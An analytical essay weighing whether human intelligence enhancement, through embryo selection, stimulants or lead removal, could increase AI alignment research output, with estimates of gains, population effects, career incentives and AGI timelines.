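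In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. The main limit on growth was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, so organisations mostly hired those who needed little supervision. At about the same time, Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to strengthen the field was to find more Amplifiers.

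A shortage of senior people isn't necessarily a shortage of exceptional ability. Many junior researchers might become good supervisors after five more years, and amplification would ease the shortage only if it let them learn faster. Organisations also had trouble telling who was good. Some thought even a three-month project was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

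### Paying geniuses to change fields

If alignment needs a few extraordinary people, a funder might try to hire some who have already proved themselves in other fields. Members of online forums made several such proposals. One was to offer about $5 million for a year's work to people at the level of Fields medallist Terence Tao, or perhaps to every Fields medallist. Another was to pay Tao $10 million.

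If an ordinary alignment researcher costs $200,000 a year, the $5 million spent on one recruit would pay for 25 of them. If only one recruit in five did useful work, that person would have to be worth 125 ordinary researchers for the year to justify the spending on all five. That would be hard to achieve in work that divides easily, but it might be easy if the problem needs one idea that the others would never have.

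Yudkowsky said that he would gladly pay Tao to work on alignment if Tao wanted to, but that advisers had told him people at that level can't be paid to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that attempts with university professors had not gone well. Supporters of the idea replied that good professors are a poor test of what someone like Tao would do, and that von Neumann had sometimes done contract work for extraordinary sums. They wanted someone to test the idea by making the offer.

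Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that such people probably wouldn't produce great alignment work even if they accepted. They had made their names in fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is good, and might do worse without that feedback. They had also chosen fields where genius is easy to recognise. He thought they probably lacked whatever rare ability lets someone notice the dangers unprompted, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He conceded that very talented people had a better chance than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and well read.

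Yudkowsky's point about feedback is reasonable. The evidence that mathematical ability at school predicts mathematical research doesn't show that it predicts success at a problem without clear answers. One sceptic of the Tao proposals argued that mathematicians explore a known domain, whereas alignment researchers have to predict what will happen in a new one. But other participants noted that Tao has done serious applied work, including on image processing, so his ability isn't limited to one narrow subject. Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker for empirical alignment research, where experiments provide feedback and other people can judge the results.

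He had slightly more hope for promising large rewards to anyone who had already done good work. Funders would not need to predict who will succeed, but if they can't tell good work from bad, they will have the same trouble awarding the prize.

Tao has since taken up AI work close to his own subject. In April 2026 a team including Tao won $5 million over three years from DARPA, the American defence research agency, to develop AI tools for mathematics, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). This fits the advisers' view that interest matters more than money, but it doesn't show whether he would accept a good offer to work on alignment. People who move into alignment on their own initiative are already motivated. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts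 to move into AI safety.

### Strategic judgement

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* questioned whether more intelligence would lead to more alignment research. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure he later lowered, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and Tao is not either. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the risk, but that no longer explains why so few work on it. He inferred that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, more intelligent people could create new strategic problems without getting better at solving them.

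Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this question through. He guessed that amplification would be very valuable, but that it would also be important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise children in a healthy intellectual culture.

Intelligence could be very strongly associated with working on AI risk even though almost no highly intelligent people do it. If 300 of the roughly 600 people in technical safety work had an IQ above 145, that would be one in 37,000 of the 11 million people with IQs that high, compared with about one in 27 million of everyone else. The more intelligent group would be over 700 times as likely to do the work. The 300 is an invented figure, and such a difference could arise because technical jobs require high intelligence, not because more intelligent people have better strategic judgement.

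People may also stay away for reasons other than poor judgement. Some think the risk is small, some believe they can do more good elsewhere, and others can't get a job in a field with few supervisors. Staying away is a strategic failure only if they are wrong about these things.

Yudkowsky thinks the ability to notice fatal problems unprompted is separate from ordinary talent, and he doesn't know how to train it. His evidence is that nobody else had written a list of such problems comparable to his, although he had spent years trying to find people who could replace him. A critic suggested that other researchers might not have thought such a list worth writing. This is plausible, so the lack of another list is poor evidence that nobody else had the ability.

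More intelligent people might also make different decisions about capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen hopes that more able leaders of AI companies would understand the danger more vividly and stop, much as someone who understands exponential growth takes the first cases of an epidemic seriously. He adds that researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings from many people who were clearly more able than they were. But he also worries that very intelligent people might become overconfident and trust themselves to manage the risk. Intelligence could therefore make people more or less cautious, and nobody has yet separated its effect from those of money and status.

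### Which premises depend on the kind of alignment work

The case that alignment rewards ability differently from capabilities work is strongest for conceptual research and weakest for problems whose solutions can already be scored, as in the study where AI agents competed against 28 safety researchers to correct known faults in small models.

| Premise | Correcting a fault that has a score | Experiments on current models | Theory about systems nobody has built |
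|---|---|---|---|
| There are few useful experiments | False | Mostly false, except for problems that appear late | Largely true |
| Ideas rarely combine | Doubtful, since researchers can test combinations | Varies between projects | Plausible |
| The work is serial | Mostly false | Partly true, since supervision is scarce | Plausible |
| Traits beyond IQ limit output | Less important, since the score exposes errors | Important for choosing and interpreting experiments | Probably most important |
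| There is no second try | False | False while the models are too weak to do great harm | True if the first real test is a dangerous system |

Whether there is a second try depends on how people use the research as well as on the research itself. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a small model a thousand times and still have only one chance to find out whether the result holds for a much more capable system. The people who decide when to rely on that result may therefore need rare judgement even if those who produced it do not.

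Capabilities research varies in the same way. Improving a model's score is more like correcting a measured fault than inventing a new theory of intelligence, though improving scores and inventing theories both count as capabilities work. Returns to ability could well differ more between exploratory and measurable work than between alignment and capabilities.

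## How gains from cognitive enhancement would reach research output

An intervention that makes people more intelligent affects research output only through several steps. It has to raise ability by a useful amount in enough people. Some of those people must also have the other skills that research requires, choose research as a career and train for years before they produce anything. If each of six steps halved the effect, less than 2% of it would remain.

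### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos and transfers one at a time. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by using such scores to choose an embryo. They expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and thought larger effects were possible if families repeated the selection over generations.

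The gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score. If a score explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in ability, choosing the top scorer of $n$ embryos instead of a random one should raise IQ by

$$\text{gain} = 15 \times E_n \times \sqrt{R^2/2}$$

Here $E_n$ is the expected best of $n$ draws from a bell curve, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by two because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that in the whole population.

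| Score | Share of variance explained | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores available in 2019 | about 4% | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Limit that one critic derived from sibling studies | 14% | 4.6 points | 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics' claim, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7 points |
| All common variants, on an older estimate | 33% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Half of all variance | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

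The first row comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, who stressed that the result for any one child is very uncertain. They also tested the method for height, which is easier to predict than intelligence, in real families with many grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7 of 28 families and was shorter than the family average in 5, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

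In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out, citing the company's white paper, that parents who would otherwise have used an average embryo gain half of that, about 7 points. A 7-point gain is still more than double the 2019 estimate.

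Even 7 points is optimistic, because ten healthy embryos is a lot for one couple and transfers often fail. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try the embryos in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until one succeeds, the average gain from ten embryos drops to about 5 points.

### Disputes over the scores

One week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its existing service can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the main American professional body for fertility doctors had called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that geneticists disagree about the screening.

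The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the maximum gain below what Nucleus claims. It cites a large sibling study's estimate that common genetic variants explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. At that figure, selecting among ten embryos would gain only about 6 IQ points, even with a perfect polygenic score. For comparison, when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

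Measurement error may explain much of the disagreement. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The study's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and when people retake it, their scores correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus corrected for this noise, so its 19% is an estimate for underlying ability. If the same correction applied to the 14%, that figure would rise to about 23%, and the limit for ten embryos would be nearly 8 points.

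Correcting for random errors on a short test is reasonable, since those errors have no effect on what a child can do. But the correction can't show that the test measures the kind of ability that research needs. A score trained on short verbal and numerical puzzles might partly select for skill at such puzzles.

The scores may also reflect social circumstances. Parents who did well at school pass on their genes and also raise their children in homes full of books, so a variant can predict success without causing it. Emily Merchant of UC Davis cites a score for years of education that explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. A company that used the 15% figure in the formula above would overstate the gain by about 70%.

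Comparisons between siblings largely avoid this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits. Nucleus's 19% comes from such a comparison, though only among people of European ancestry. Nobody can yet check the prediction on children whose parents selected them as embryos for intelligence. The company began scoring embryos in 2025. *Foretelling the Future*, a review from the same year, notes that most data on polygenic embryo screening come from modelling.

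### Stimulants and lead

Drugs for adults could in principle help much sooner. *How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, raised test performance by about 0.2 SD. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, raised it by about 0.1 SD, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. These gains last only while the drug is active.

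These drugs may not help at all with harder tasks. In *Not So Smart?* (Bowman et al., 2023), 40 healthy adults took each drug and a placebo on different days, then tried to choose the most valuable set of items that would stay under a rucksack's weight limit. On the drugs, people put in more effort but searched less systematically, and their solutions were no better. Those who did best on the placebo tended to do worse on methylphenidate. The puzzle is only a rough stand-in for research, but both depend on deciding what to try next, so these results are a reason to doubt that a better score on an attention test means better research.

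Preventing harm to children's brains can reach many more people. In the 2026 forum post *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen argues for funding human intelligence amplification. A commenter claimed that a charity working against lead exposure raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic if true, but that he mainly wants to increase the number of extremely able people, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated.

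His first reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose lead lowers every child's IQ in a region by 3 points. If IQ follows a bell curve, removing the lead would make people more than 4 standard deviations above the old average about 2.3 times as common there.

### Larger gains that nobody has demonstrated

Several proposed methods would go well beyond choosing from one batch of embryos. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a possible gain of several standard deviations in a fraction of one human generation. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

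Making eggs this way would also give parents far more embryos to choose from in a single round, but the gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points and the best of 1,000 about 15. Repeating the process has the advantage of creating new combinations of variants in each round.

Another proposal is to edit many variants in one embryo, perhaps in several rounds. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, says editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Editing also requires more knowledge than selection, because a polygenic score can use variants that have no effect themselves but usually sit near ones that do, and editing those variants would change nothing.

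Benson-Tilsen is more optimistic. In a discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. A reader offered what he called a wild guess of about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes.

All predictions of gains of 2 SD or more come from adding up the small effects of genetic variants measured in ordinary people. These effects might not keep adding up in someone who carries far more of the favourable variants than anyone alive. A calculation can therefore use these gains only as assumptions.

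### How many more exceptional people

A small gain for everyone, or a large gain for a few, can greatly increase the number of people at the top of the range. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that a share $f$ of births receive a gain of $d$ SD. Suppose also that these children would otherwise have been average as a group, with the usual spread. If $Q(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $x$ SD above the mean, the number of people above a threshold $T$ changes by a factor of

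$$(1-f) + f\,\frac{Q(T-d)}{Q(T)}$$

| Threshold | 0.5 SD for everyone | 0.5 SD for 1% of births | 2 SD for 1% of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD (IQ 130) | 2.9 times as many | 2% more | 21% more |
| +3 SD (IQ 145) | 4.6 times | 4% more | 2.2 times |
| +4 SD (IQ 160) | 7.3 times | 6% more | 8.2 times |

Embryo selection that gave 1% of births a gain of 0.5 SD would hardly change the number of exceptional people, even though both figures are high. The gain is slightly more than the best current claim for selecting among ten embryos, and IVF accounts for only about one American birth in 40. Above +4 SD, a gain of 2 SD for 1% of births would add about as many people as a gain of 0.5 SD for everyone, although it would raise the population average by only 0.02 SD. At the two lower thresholds, the gain for everyone would add far more people.

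In a country with 4 million births a year, about 127 children born each year would normally be above +4 SD. If 1% of the children born each year, or 40,000, gained 2 SD, about 910 of them would pass that level. Many of the other 98% would still be very able.

The formula overstates the effect of embryo selection, because selection doesn't raise every child's score by the same amount. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo in each family also makes children's scores more alike, so fewer are far above the new average. If every family chose from ten embryos and gained 7 points on average, people above +4 SD would become about 4.4 times as common, while the formula predicts 6.7 times.

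The assumption that users are average matters even more, but it probably makes the estimate too low. IVF is expensive, and parents who pay extra for an intelligence score may be unusually able or well educated. Suppose the 1% of children who gain 0.5 SD would otherwise have averaged +1 SD, with a standard deviation 0.9 times the population's. The number of people above +4 SD would then rise by about 73%, compared with 6% if users were average.

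A small change in the assumed average IQ greatly changes the estimated number of people with very high IQs. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, assuming a world average of 100. The commenter later got about 1 million with an average of 90, and 7.5 million with separate figures for different regions. Percentage changes are a bit more reliable than counts, but they also assume that IQ follows a bell curve at levels where tests can't check it.

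### From a test score to research output

AI Futures Project's model implies that research taste rises by a factor of about 1.55 per SD among researchers, a figure that rests largely on intuition. To apply it to enhancement, we also need to know how much taste improves when intelligence does. The table compares full carry-over, where one SD of intelligence adds one SD of taste, with a purely illustrative carry-over of 0.3.

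| Gain in intelligence | Output if all of it carries over | Output if 0.3 of it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD (about the effect of methylphenidate) | 1.09 times | 1.03 times |
| 0.5 SD (slightly above the best claim for ten embryos) | 1.25 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 SD (not demonstrated) | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points (not demonstrated) | 4.3 times | 1.55 times |

These multipliers apply to someone who would have become a researcher anyway. If 1% of researchers had gained 0.5 SD, total output would be 0.07% to 0.25% higher. The multipliers could be too low, because one SD in the whole population is probably a larger difference than one SD among laboratory staff.

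We couldn't infer from a correlation between intelligence and research taste how much raising someone's intelligence would change their taste. If the correlation were 0.3, people 2 SD above average in intelligence would be, on average, 0.6 SD above average in taste. But raising someone's intelligence by 2 SD might change their taste by more or less than that.

If excellent teachers had improved both intelligence and taste, the correlation could be 0.3 even though intelligence has no effect on taste, and enhancement would not improve taste. Or intelligence might help people win places at the best laboratories, where they learn taste from colleagues. Enhancement would then work for the first few people, but not if everyone were enhanced, because the number of places would stay the same. The correlation could also be too low if the laboratory hired the people in the sample for being strong in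 either intelligence or taste.

The best evidence would come from comparing siblings raised in the same home, to see whether the one with the higher polygenic score also does better research. Few families include two researchers, so the study would need an enormous sample. Even then, it would cover only ordinary differences between siblings, which are much smaller than the gains advocates hope for.

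Other skills can also hold output back. If output is the harmonic mean of four skills that start out equal, doubling one raises output by only 14%. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase, so enhancement would in practice mean raising IQ. It compares the result to a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One of its readers feared "mass producing tech wizards" with average wisdom, and wanted a test for wisdom so that people could select for that instead.

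Parents could select for two traits if both had a score, but each would improve less. If the traits were unrelated and equally predictable, giving them equal weight would reduce the gain in each from 7 points to about 5. No comparable score exists for patience or good judgement, so those traits would have to arise by chance. Of the 910 children a year above +4 SD in the example, about 21 would also be at least 2 SD above average in patience, if the two traits are unrelated. Requiring a third unrelated trait at that level would leave about one child every two years.

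Enhancement could also change other traits. A commenter on *New cause area* worried that selecting for intelligence would produce less sociable and less happy people. Benson-Tilsen replied that the main example he knows of is a weak positive correlation, about 0.2, between IQ and autism, and that most other psychiatric conditions are less common among people with high IQs. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a different reason for caution. For several psychological traits, including intelligence, the variants that seem to raise a trait in children seem to lower it when only the parents carry them. The essay concludes that the data contain some distortion that nobody yet understands, and doesn't claim that the pattern is a real biological effect.

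### Where enhanced people would work

Benson-Tilsen assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to people with good intentions would be wrong and impractical. Enhanced people would therefore choose their own careers.

He divides capabilities research into resource-heavy "Red" work and idea-driven "Blue" work, which would attract enhanced people for different reasons. Companies doing Red research have the money to recruit enhanced people deliberately, and children who grow up hearing warnings about AI will also hear about the salaries. He thinks Blue research appeals to very intelligent people, especially those who never fit comfortably into society, because it offers hard technical puzzles that one person can work on alone.

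Red research is also easier for governments to stop. It needs large data centres, whose chips and power consumption officials can detect. Blue research is difficult even to define in law, because it needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Benson-Tilsen thinks Red research is more likely to trigger a sudden surge in AI capabilities at any given time, but that Blue research is the main source of long-run progress towards AGI. If he is right, enhancement would speed up Blue research the most, even though it is harder to regulate.

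Regulators would gain less from cognitive enhancement. They mostly need time to explain the danger, negotiate and persuade, and he doubts that a shortage of difficult ideas slows them down. Alignment research, like any work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone, also lacks the money that draws people into capabilities work.

Whether alignment gains ground on capabilities depends on how much each field grows relative to its size. Roughly 600 people do technical safety work, while four leading AI companies have more than 11,000 employees, a ratio of about 1 to 18. If 100 enhanced people entered AI and 20 of them chose alignment, alignment would grow by 3.3% and the companies by 0.7%. If only 5 chose alignment, both would grow by about 0.8%. Alignment could therefore gain ground even if most enhanced people worked on capabilities. However, many company employees aren't researchers,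 and one exceptional arrival might matter more in one field than in the other.

A sceptic on the *New cause area* page asked what percentage of the world's most intelligent people now work on reducing existential risk. If one in a thousand of the example's 910 children above +4 SD did so, there would be about one more such researcher a year. The sceptic also thought that the first users would be rich, ambitious parents whose children already had good prospects, and that children raised to believe they were superior might not become altruistic.

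Benson-Tilsen expects the price to fall and many ordinary parents to want the technology. But he worries that parents who ignore reasons for caution about enhancement might raise children who ignore reasons for caution about AI. A close-knit first generation of enhanced people might also all make the same mistakes, and other people might trust them too much to object.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* responds to the general fear that making people more intelligent will lead to more capabilities research. It first argues that if enhancement would increase the risk from AI, but making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce it, the present level of intelligence would have to be the best possible one, which would be a strange coincidence. The essay acknowledges that this isn't a proof. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the counterargument that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid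 change in either direction could weaken them. The present level might then be safer than a sudden jump, even if it isn't the best one in the long run.

He also thinks enhancement would weaken the motives for building AGI. People who hope AGI will cure cancer would have less reason to take the risk if millions of geniuses were already working on cures. Gifted children would have more friends like themselves and might prefer doing science with other people to building a machine scientist. If enhancement were available to everyone, the majority who don't want anyone to build AGI would also get better at restraining the few who want to build it.

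His last reply is that a society which turns intelligence into danger has a deeper problem, and that solving it will take intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. Enhanced people would start their careers under the incentives that exist when they grow up, and they could speed up capabilities research for years before anyone reformed those incentives.

### The delay

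A commenter on *New cause area* put the time from birth to active research at 20 to 25 years or more and called this the biggest problem with the idea. Benson-Tilsen puts it at 15 to 20 years, because von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. But few enhanced people would match von Neumann, and most fields now require long training. A child born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, whereas METR forecasts that AI will be doing nearly all AI research by late 2032.

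Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement can't help if AGI arrives first, but he thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He estimates that speeding up strong enhancement so that it makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, even assuming fairly short AGI timelines.

Suppose AGI has the same chance $h$ of arriving in each year and would be fatal unless the world had become safe by then. The reduction in risk is the chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50:

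$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

If $h$ is 5%, AGI has an even chance of arriving within about 14 years, and the reduction is 5 percentage points. If $h$ is 10%, the reduction is 1 point, and if $h$ is 20%, it is about 0.01 points. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the probability that AGI takes more than 40 years to arrive, and assuming a constant yearly chance makes that probability higher than many forecasters would put it. The estimate also assumes that enhancement is certain to make the world safe. If its chance of success were one in ten, each figure would be a tenth as large.

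Many advocates connect enhancement with a pause in AI development. If AI would otherwise be doing nearly all AI research by late 2032, a pause would have to last about 15 to 20 years for children born in 2027 to become researchers before it ended. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause or slowdown the top priority, but thinks people would still need a long-term way out afterwards. A pause would also give unenhanced alignment researchers those years to work, so the benefit of enhancement is whatever enhanced researchers could add to that work.

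Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen supports research on adult enhancement but doubts that it would be faster. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by comparing existing people, but nobody has comparable data on drugs or implants that might make a healthy brain much more capable. A researcher with a new brain drug would have to try it on a person without knowing whether it would work, or test it on chimpanzees, whose improvement at a task like termite-fishing might not predict better creative problem-solving in people.

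One commenter proposed instead making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement quickly. Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research, replied that alignment is nowhere near on track and that more money for it hardly helps at the moment. He would rather spend the next dollar on enhancement or on efforts to ban AGI research worldwide, which he acknowledges is controversial. He isn't sure whether enhanced people would help more by solving alignment or by finding some other way to make the world safe.

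The prospect of enhancement could also affect AI development decades before any enhanced person starts work. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a credible plan for abundant human intelligence would make AGI seem less necessary. A sceptic answered that people build AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than enhanced humans. Benson-Tilsen says he isn't confident either way. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also raises the possibility that AI companies would hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or restrain them, in which case the harm would come long before the benefits of enhancement.

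When pressed on whether enhancement should be a top priority now, Benson-Tilsen asked only that some people investigate whether it deserves much more investment. The commenter who had raised the problem of delay was willing to support spending a small share of the money on it as a hedge.
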